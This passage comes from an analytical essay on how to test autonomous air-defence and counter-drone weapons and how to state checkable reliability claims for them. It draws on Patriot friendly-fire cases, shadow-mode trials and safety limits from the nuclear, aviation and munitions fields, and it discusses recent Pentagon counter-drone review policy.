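Friendly aircraft are also in short supply. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, in DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2025, says that the Army has no fighter aircraft of its own for testing how well air-defence systems track and identify aircraft, and must borrow them from the other services. At 20 passes a day, 3,000 passes would take 150 flying days. DOT&E also says that the airspace over the ranges is too small for modern weapons, and that safety, security and cost limit live tests. Testing autonomous weapons may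 be even harder. According to Inside Defense, another DOT&E report found that no test range was ready to test fully autonomous or AI systems realistically.

The enemy's behaviour in war is even harder to reproduce. Armed forces keep some radar and jamming settings in reserve so that nobody can record them in peacetime and prepare a defence. Testers can imitate only what their intelligence services know about. DOT&E reports that rival powers develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated models of them, and that recent tests of ships' electronic-warfare equipment had only two threat models validated by US intelligence agencies. For missile defence, DOT&E lists realistic imitations of enemy missiles among its five main challenges, the same five as the previous year.

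The same secrecy limits trials with friendly aircraft. If pilots save some of their own jamming techniques for war, the battery will first encounter friendly jets using them while it is under attack.

### Running the weapon with firing disabled

The most promising way to get more trials is to run a battery in automatic mode beside a busy airfield with its launchers disconnected. Testers would compare the logged launch commands with flight records to see what the battery would have fired at. An airfield with 100 flights a day would provide 3,000 passes in a month.

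Developers of self-driving cars already test systems without giving them control. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car whose sensors and computers can run in "ghost mode", disconnected from the steering and brakes. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) suggests a "shadow deployment", in which the system under test runs in its real environment while another, proven system performs the task.

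An army could do the same during a war. The crew would fight in semi-automatic mode while a separate computer received the same radar data and recorded what automatic mode would have done. Such trials would involve real jamming, real attackers and tired friendly pilots, so they would be much better evidence than a month of trials beside a peacetime airfield.

Trials with the launchers disconnected would still not test what happens after the launch command. When a Patriot battery fired at a false missile track in 2003, according to Hawley, the interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached, searched for a missile and found the F/A-18. If the launchers had been disconnected, the log would have shown a launch command against a false track. Reviewers might well have dismissed it as a harmless false alarm, because the battery had not classified any aircraft as a target.

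With its dive disabled, the munition stays at altitude and never gets the closer view that might have made it abort. Its log could therefore contain attacks that a live munition would have broken off.

Working out what would have happened is a general problem with such trials. Salako and Muhammad discuss software that brakes a car to avoid a collision. If the car brakes and nothing happens, braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash, and engineers have to estimate what would have happened without braking, using a model that could be wrong. For the battery, the first decision is easier to judge, because an aircraft is friendly whether or not anyone fires at it. Later decisions are harder to judge because a real launch might have made the pilot turn sharply, which could have made the jet look more like a missile to the next battery.

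People also behave differently when they know that nothing can fire. A crew might watch less carefully, or let the software run when they would otherwise have stopped it. The trial then measures the software reasonably well, but not the software and crew together.

The weapon has to be physically disabled during a trial, because relying on a software setting could cause the kind of accident the trial was meant to study. The commanders who put the Patriot launchers on standby in 2003 also believed they had prevented automatic firing, but a single misunderstood order undid this.

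### Counting near misses

Near misses are more frequent than erroneous engagements, so testers can learn from them sooner. Near misses include wrong classifications that never led to a shot and cases where a battery locked on to a friendly aircraft before the crew intervened.

In semi-automatic mode, operators produce a kind of near miss whenever they reject a recommendation to fire at a friendly jet. If we assume that automatic mode would have fired each time, 12 rejections in 6,000 passes by friendly aircraft would suggest an error rate of 1 in 500 passes. The Army could collect this evidence without turning automatic mode on.

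Rejected recommendations in semi-automatic mode are evidence of what automatic mode would do only if both modes use the same logic, and in the original Patriot they probably did not. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the engagement logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles. Hawley describes this logic as quite different from that of semi-automatic mode. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because the alternative was a nuclear explosion, and because its missiles worked at the edge of space, where there were no airliners.

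Near misses are useful only if somebody records them properly. According to Hawley, there were anecdotal reports of close calls between Patriots in automatic mode and friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but anecdotes don't establish how many close calls occurred or how many opportunities there were for one. The crews who noticed close calls may also have been more attentive than others.

Salako and Muhammad show that a record that omits the type of error can leave an assessor more confident than a detailed one would. They compare two sceptical assessors with the same starting beliefs, who both learn that a classifier has made one mistake. The assessor who isn't told whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger can regain 95% confidence after enough further runs without error. The one who is told can never regain it, because their starting beliefs allow that a good classifier might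 almost never make that kind of mistake. This is a worst case, and it disappears if both assessors accept that even a good classifier occasionally makes each kind of mistake. But it is a reason to log whether the battery nearly fired at a friend or nearly let a missile through, and not just that something went wrong.

### Exercises and staged encounters

Exercises can reveal a serious fault years before a war. The Defense Science Board found that Mode IV, the coded radio query for identifying friendly aircraft, performed very poorly in Iraq in 2003. The board called this "not exactly a surprise" because many training exercises had shown the same thing. It was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting repair.

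A lack of trials was therefore not the only reason for the losses in 2003. The exercises had shown that identification was unreliable, and the military did not act on that evidence. Finding a fault takes far fewer trials than showing that faults are rare. Ten failed queries in an afternoon are enough to prove that something is wrong, but it takes 3,000 successful ones to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

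Exercises do not provide the failure rate in war. The participants usually know the plan, friendly pilots play the enemy, and the organizers want everyone to get home safely. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced something they had not trained for. An error rate from an exercise that kept to its script would probably understate the rate in war.

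Testers can try to correct for this by staging difficult encounters. They might fly friendly jets with broken transponders past the battery while jamming is on and target drones arrive from the same direction. This produces in a week what might occur once in years of peacetime service.

Staged trials have a further problem, which is well known in research on self-driving cars. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that even testing every scenario on a list does not show how much risk remains. Calculating that risk requires knowing how often each scenario occurs in real use. Car developers can find out by observing traffic. Nobody can observe the next war, so testers have to guess how often a friendly jet with a broken transponder will appear under heavy jamming.

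Staged tests may also find faults that rarely cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. A test team could find and fix dozens of such faults in the battery and hardly change how often it fires at friendly jets. Random exposure to ordinary operations first reveals the faults that cause failures most often. But those operations have to resemble the ones the claim covers, and peacetime service does not resemble war.

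A further difficulty, acknowledged in the Department of Defense's guidebook on testing autonomous systems, is that testers do not know how an AI component will perform in scenarios they have not tried if they cannot see how it reaches its decisions. If the battery uses a neural network and correctly handles jets at 3,000 and 5,000 metres, testers can only assume that it will do the same at 4,000 metres.

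Simulation can supply millions of encounters, but *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that purely software-based simulation underestimated how much the behaviour of real vehicles varies.

### How much credit to give for peacetime trials

Ignoring thousands of failure-free peacetime trials altogether would waste evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) offers a method for giving old evidence partial credit when conditions change. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven safely through a winter and now has to drive in summer. Difficult scenarios, such as rain in the dark, make up 14% of winter driving but only 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous.

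Before seeing any driving, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor wants to check a less demanding claim, that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter data, the assessor's confidence in that claim is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9%, roughly the same increase as 120 extra summer scenarios would give. Further winter driving adds very little.

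This ratio of roughly eight to one applies when the same software moves from harder conditions to easier ones. A battery that goes from peace to war moves the other way. Its assessor would have to be confident that the battery is no more likely to fire at a friendly jet in war than in peace, and hardly anyone would believe that. Without that confidence, the peacetime trials would count for little or nothing under this method, however many there were.

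The method is more useful for predicting performance in easier conditions from a record in harder ones. If a Navy ship's system has a clean record under attack in the Red Sea and hasn't changed since, that record is good evidence of how the system will behave on a quiet patrol, because the patrol is almost certainly easier.

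## How to state a claim that can be checked

Engineers in several other fields have set numerical limits on the rate of accidents that are too rare or too dangerous to test for directly. Each field had to choose an exposure unit to divide by, and the reasons for those choices help in writing a reliability claim for an autonomous weapon.

### Limits in other fields

| Field | Event | Limit | Unit |
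|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons, normal conditions | Accidental nuclear detonation | 1 in a billion | Weapon lifetime |
| US nuclear weapons, in a crash or fire | Accidental nuclear detonation | 1 in a million | Accident |
| Airliners | Catastrophic failure of one kind | 1 in a billion | Flight hour |
| Fuzes | Arming or exploding before anyone starts the arming sequence | 1 in a million | Fuze |
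| Cluster submunitions | Failure to explode | 1 in 100 | Submunition |
| Driverless cars | Crash, by severity | None fixed; the usual comparison is with human drivers | Million miles |

Carl Walske, a Pentagon official responsible for atomic weapons, set the two nuclear limits in 1968. The first covers a weapon's whole lifetime because a warhead may spend decades in storage, where nothing is supposed to happen to it. The United States had about 30,000 warheads at the time. If each just met the first limit, the chance that any would ever detonate by accident in normal conditions was about 1 in 33,000.

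The second limit applies once a bomber has crashed or a fire has broken out. A bomb's designers don't control how often bombers crash, but they can influence what the bomb does in an accident. Dividing by the number of accidents therefore measures the part of the risk they can influence.

Weaver notes in *One in a Million Given the Accident* that numerous accidents and close calls have occurred, but no accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation. That record alone cannot support the one-in-a-million limit. The Pentagon lists 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, and 32 accidents without a detonation only rule out a risk above about 9% per accident. The count of 32 also depends on which events qualify. The military calls a serious accident a "Broken Arrow" and uses other names for minor damage to a weapon and for a lost or stolen one. The website Atomic Archive counts thefts and losses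 as Broken Arrows too, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023).

Engineers support the nuclear limits mainly through design. The Department of Energy requires several largely independent safety subsystems, and puts the chance that all of them fail at one in a million for two subsystems and one in a billion for three, according to Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?* These figures come from multiplying one in 1,000 by itself, which is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. If a fire that defeats the first subsystem has a one in 100 chance of also defeating the second, the chance that both fail is one in 100,000, ten times the one-in-a-million limit.

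Someone also has to decide how much risk to accept. According to Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, a 1957 report from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, assumed that accidental detonations would be acceptable if they killed about as many Americans per year, on average, as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. Hellman does not necessarily agree with that assumption, but he could see exactly what he was being asked to accept because the report stated it.

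Airline regulators used the accident record to set a limit on catastrophic failures, meaning failures that would normally destroy the aircraft. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators did not want new designs to do worse, so they allowed all the systems on an aircraft together to cause at most one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each to happen at most once per billion hours. An hour is a sensible unit here because passengers on a longer flight depend on the systems for longer.

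Nobody can test an airliner for the three billion hours (about 340,000 years) that this limit would require, so engineers calculate the failure rate from component failure rates and assumptions about the crew. For the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counter a fault in a new flight-control function. The pilots of two aircraft could not regain control in time, and 346 people died in the crashes in 2018 and 2019.

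A fuze sets off a warhead, and arming it removes the safeguards against an explosion. The American safety standard is strictest before anyone starts the arming sequence, when soldiers may be carrying the munition. From then until the munition is a safe distance away, the standard allows up to one fuze in 1,000 to arm too early. The limit is per fuze because each fuze goes through each stage once. A weapon that chooses its own targets could similarly have one limit for standby and another for automatic mode.

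Cluster munitions can fail far more often in battle than in tests. They scatter small bombs, called submunitions, and those that fail to explode can kill people who find them years later. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left at most 1% of their submunitions unexploded, but it dropped that deadline in 2017. The Congressional Research Service has reported that some manufacturers claimed failure rates of 2% to 5%, while mine-clearance specialists often found rates of 10% to 30%. Israel's M85 submunition had a failure rate of about 1% in tests, but investigators working with Norwegian People's Aid estimated about 10% after the 2006 war in Lebanon. Submunitions fail more often in mud and bushes than on the hard, flat ground of a typical test range.

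The unit also matters. One common American rocket carries 644 submunitions, so a 1% failure rate leaves about six unexploded bombs per rocket and a 10% rate leaves about 64. A farmer who has to plough the field would probably prefer a limit on the number of unexploded bombs per hectare.

Driverless cars are the closest comparison, since software makes the decisions. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues reported on 56.7 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis drove without a human driver. They gave crashes per million miles at several levels of severity, and found 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. They included crashes that other drivers caused, which avoids arguments about who was at fault. The authors work for Waymo, but American regulators publish many of the underlying crash reports.

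Even Waymo's record is weak evidence about deaths. Americans die in traffic at a rate of about 1.3 per 100 million miles, so we would expect fewer than one death if humans drove the distance that record covers. Waymo can collect more miles because its cars meet the relevant hazards every day, but an army cannot collect wartime engagements in the same way.

### What a weapon claim must state

The rest of this section uses an invented claim about a counter-drone gun at an overseas air base. The gun's radar and camera find small drones, and its automatic mode works like the battery's. The manufacturer claims fewer than one engagement of a crewed aircraft per 10,000 hours in automatic mode, at 50 friendly detections an hour.

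That sentence names an event, a unit, a mode and one condition, but two honest testers could still get different results from the same logs. They could both check a version more like the following.

| What to state | The gun at the air base |
|---|---|
| Failure event | The software orders the gun to fire at a crewed aircraft, whether or not it hits |
| Counting rule | Every such order counts, whatever caused it; repeated orders during one pass count once |
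| Exposure unit | One hour with the radar on and automatic mode selected |
| Software version and mode | Version 4.2, automatic mode |
| Mix of conditions | 50 passes an hour by friendly crewed aircraft, each counted as one detection; jamming or drone attacks in 2% of hours, with separate results for those hours |
| Data source | Logs from ten bases, which people outside the company compare with air traffic records |
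| Upper bound | One per 10,000 hours, at 95% confidence |
| What voids the claim | New identification software, a new type of friendly aircraft, or stronger jamming than in the test |

The event in the first row, an attack on a crewed aircraft, is narrow. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* reports that on 9 February 2026, US border agents at Fort Bliss, Texas, used a Pentagon laser to shoot down metallic party balloons that they thought were drug cartels' drones. People made that decision, so it does not count against any autonomous weapon. But if the gun's software made the same mistake, the first row would leave it out. The manufacturer should publish a second figure for attacks on any non-target, partly because software that cannot recognize a balloon may also have trouble with a glider.

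The version number matters because retraining a neural network can change its behaviour even if nobody edits the rest of the program. Under Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, software teams must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules cover AI as a programming tool, not AI inside a weapon, but the same kind of record would let a tester confirm that the gun at the base runs the software from the trial.

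A reliability claim has to cover the operating mode that crews will use. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can apparently carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. An error rate from missions where an operator makes that decision would not belong in a claim about the drone acting alone.

The gun's own log is not enough as a data source. If the software misclassifies a light aircraft as a drone and fires the gun, the log will show a correct engagement of a drone. Testers can find the error only by comparing the log with an independent source, such as air traffic records or the pilot's account.

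The last row states when the claim stops applying. One model is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which requires a new senior review when a weapon or its expected use differs "substantially" from what officials approved. People can disagree about what counts as substantial, but a manufacturer can be more exact about a single weapon, for example by treating any change to the identification software as substantial.

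A reliability claim can also stop applying partway through a mission. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is then unclear whether the order allows the drones to hunt for the tanks one by one. If testers measured the error rate against tanks in formation, that rate would not apply to the hunt, even if the order allowed it.

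A new software version may not need a full new trial. The directive already calls for testing after changes, with automated tools where feasible, to confirm that critical safety features still work. If the ten bases stored their raw radar and camera data, testers could replay every recorded pass through the new version in much less time than the original trial took, and see whether the update had broken anything that used to work. Replaying the recordings would give fair evidence of the new error rate only if the developers had not used them to tune the software, and it could not show how the gun would handle aircraft that did not fly past during the trial.

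### Working through the numbers

Under the zero-failure rule, the manufacturer needs about 30,000 hours of operation without an error. Running day and night, one gun would take almost three and a half years to reach that total, while one gun at each of ten bases would take 125 days. If one error occurs, the manufacturer needs about 47,000 hours, or almost 200 days at the ten bases. The guns can run with firing disabled, so the test doesn't have to put any aircraft at risk.

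At 50 detections an hour, one error per 10,000 hours is the same as one per 500,000 detections. If the base faces 20 real drone attacks in those 10,000 hours and the gun engages all of them, one of its 21 engagements, or nearly 5%, is an attack on a crewed aircraft. All three rates describe the same gun, but a commander deciding whether to trust a warning that the gun is about to fire needs the rate per engagement.

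Nothing so far shows that one per 10,000 hours is good enough. Ten bases that left their guns in automatic mode all the time would accumulate 240 hours a day, so at the limit they would fire at a crewed aircraft about every six weeks. No air force would accept that. The limit can instead be set by working backwards, as the Sandia report did, from what an air force might tolerate. If that were one such engagement per decade across the ten bases, the limit would be one per 876,000 hours. Showing it with the same ten guns would take 30 years without an error.

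The air force could instead use automatic mode only during attacks, perhaps for ten hours a month at each base. That would total 1,200 hours a year, so a rate of one error per 10,000 hours would mean about one error every eight years. This looks much better, and a sensible commander would probably use the gun this way.

But all of those hours would now be under attack, and the 125-day trial contained few like them. If 2% of its 30,000 hours involved jamming or drones, only 600 hours are relevant. If no errors occurred in them, the upper bound on the error rate is one per 200 hours. At 1,200 hours a year, the trial would therefore rule out only rates above about six engagements of crewed aircraft a year. The manufacturer could truthfully claim an upper bound of one error per 10,000 hours for the whole trial, but that claim would be nearly useless for the air force's intended use of the gun.

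Testers could narrow this gap by staging more passes by friendly aircraft under jamming. Designers could also borrow from nuclear safety and add a barrier that does not depend on the software, such as a mechanical stop that keeps the barrel from pointing at the runway's approach path. Engineers could test the stop separately, and it would keep working after a software update. But a drone could attack along the path the stop blocks the gun from covering, so the manufacturer would also have to report how many real attacks the gun missed with the stop in place.

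### When old evidence carries over

This question has practical consequences because a Pentagon memorandum of 28 September 2026 limits repeat safety reviews of counter-drone systems. Once a system has passed a weapons safety review, the armed services may not repeat the review for an identical configuration and use case unless a "material change" creates a new risk, according to a Pentagon release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Officials must also use other agencies' existing test results and approvals to speed up decisions for commanders who face the same threat, ExecutiveGov reports.

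Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, will keep the shared technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. A corrected copy of the directive followed on 5 November. The changes described in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) concern legal staff and the routing of legal reviews, so the rule on reusing safety reviews appears to stand.

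Much of this is sensible. If the Army has shown that a gun's ammunition does not explode when dropped, the Air Force learns nothing by repeating the test. The same holds for tests of the gun's wiring and emergency stop, because none of these results depends much on where the gun stands.

The number of misidentifications per hour depends on how many friendly aircraft the gun detects. Suppose the gun made at most one error per 500,000 detections at a quiet base with five friendly aircraft an hour, which is at most one error per 100,000 hours. At a base with 50 an hour, the same error rate per detection would give at most one error per 10,000 hours, even though both bases would list the use case as air-base defence and the configuration would be identical. Only the rate per detection carries over between these bases, and even that is doubtful if the busy base also has low-flying helicopters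 that the quiet one lacked.

It is also unclear who would notice a "material change". An official at the second base would have to know that helicopters are new to the software before asking for another review. A claim that stated its mix of conditions and listed what would void it would let the official easily check the list against the base's own traffic and, if nothing differed, approve the gun the same day. Standard tests would also help. ExecutiveGov reports that the task force adopted testing guidelines for counter-drone equipment in March.

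An earlier safety review may have concentrated on accidental firing, explosions and injuries to the crew without measuring misidentification. In that case, its conclusions cannot provide a misidentification rate.

### The case for speed

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set up the task force in August 2025, saying that the Pentagon "must focus on speed over process", according to TWZ's *New Pentagon task force aims to accelerate drone defense*. The argument for speed is serious. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. In June 2025 Ukraine used small quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia, and an American base without suitable defences could be attacked in the same way.

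Delaying use of the invented gun could do harm. With 20 attacks per 10,000 hours, ten bases would face about 60 attacks during the 125 days of testing. In automatic mode, the gun would fire at about three crewed aircraft in that time if its error rate were at the claimed limit. If the other defences were poor and each drone could destroy a parked bomber or a barracks, waiting for the full test might lead to more deaths than the gun's mistakes would. Officials who count only erroneous engagements would miss this, and would prefer a battery that never fires, because their count leaves out the harm from attacks that are not stopped.

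The memo addresses that bias by making officials treat delay as an operational risk. An official who rejects a request must give a written reason, and the requester notifies the Secretary's office if 30 days pass without a decision. The corrected copy tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The Pentagon's release doesn't mention a matching record of the risk an official accepts by approving a weapon. Asking for one number for each risk would be fairer and take little extra time.

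In this example, the air force could use the gun while testing it. Crews could operate it in manual mode from the first day, with automatic mode running in the background and unable to fire. They would lose some speed against a large swarm, but the base would have a defence and the test hours would accumulate.

The memo's interim approvals could work the same way. Two officials could easily disagree about whether a risk is "low or manageable", and using a number would probably be faster than arguing. After 12 and a half days at ten bases, the gun would have run for 3,000 hours. If it made no errors in that time, the upper bound on its error rate would be one per 1,000 hours. An official could write that figure into a temporary approval, restrict automatic mode to attacks that the crew could not handle manually, and set a date for updating the figure.

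### Whether a number gives false precision

Critics can fairly object that a figure such as one failure per 10,000 hours looks more exact than the evidence behind it. The test might have missed the conditions that matter, the trials were not fully independent, and the next war will be different. Officials might also stop thinking about risks that the number leaves out.

A rough estimate can be enough to make a decision. In a chapter on the risk of nuclear war, Hellman argues that estimates accurate only to within a factor of 10 or 100 can be useful. If nuclear deterrence failed once in 100 million years, he would consider the risk acceptable. At 1% a year, a child born today would more likely than not experience a nuclear war. Even a rough estimate can distinguish between these two cases.

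Suppose experts agree only that the gun mistakenly fires at a crewed aircraft between once per 1,000 hours and once per 100,000 hours in automatic mode. Ten guns kept constantly in that mode would then make this error between every four days and every 14 months. An air force that tolerates one such error per decade would reject constant automatic mode even at the lower rate.

The objection is stronger against a single best estimate than against an upper bound. "No errors in 3,000 hours, so at most one per 1,000 hours under these conditions" shows how little testing there has been. Calling the system "highly reliable" instead would hide that uncertainty and make the claim harder to dispute. But the number has to appear with its conditions, because without them it can mislead people more than an adjective would.

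### Whether publishing the conditions helps the enemy

Armed forces have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret. An enemy who learned that the gun had never faced a certain kind of jamming would have a good reason to try it. Knowing how the software recognizes friendly aircraft would be even more useful, because the enemy could make a drone imitate one.

Militaries do not need to keep the whole claim secret. The nuclear limits have been public for decades, although the designs meant to satisfy them are classified. For the gun, the Pentagon could publish the event, the counting rule, the unit, the number of hours and the upper bound. It could describe the conditions broadly, such as "600 hours under jamming", and put the frequencies and power levels in a classified annex. An enemy would learn little from this except that the gun had operated under some jamming.

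Outsiders would then have to trust whoever read the annex, so that person should not work for the manufacturer or for the office that is buying the gun. The Department of War Office of Inspector General, for example, has the necessary access. Its *Evaluation of the Military Services' Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (April 2026) announced a review of how the services carry out the task force's policy on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems. The review's stated objective does not mention error rates, but the inspectors could ask for them.

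Secrecy is a bigger problem when the public figure would reveal a weakness. If the upper bound on the error rate under jamming were one error per 20 hours, publishing it would encourage an enemy to jam. Officials might reasonably withhold that figure, but they should then also stop advertising the better figure for conditions without jamming.

### Whether escalation can have a rate

The critics are right that no test can measure a foreign government's response, so no one can honestly claim a tested escalation rate for the gun.

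Testers can still put a limit on how often the event that might start the escalation occurs. Suppose the air base is near a border, and one aircraft from a neighbouring country passes within range every hour. If the gun makes one error per 500,000 detections, the guns at ten such bases would together fire at a neighbour's aircraft about once every six years. The true rate could easily be higher, because the neighbour's aircraft lack the codes carried by the 50 friendly aircraft that pass each hour.

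The chance of a military response might be anywhere from 1% to nearly 100%, so the guns might widen a conflict as rarely as once every 570 years or as often as once every six. That range is too wide to call an escalation rate, and testing at the base would not narrow it. But a government that would not accept firing at a neighbour's aircraft once every six years can refuse automatic mode near the border without estimating the response. A government that would accept that risk only because it expects the neighbour not to respond militarily should publish that estimate next to the test result and name the people who made it.
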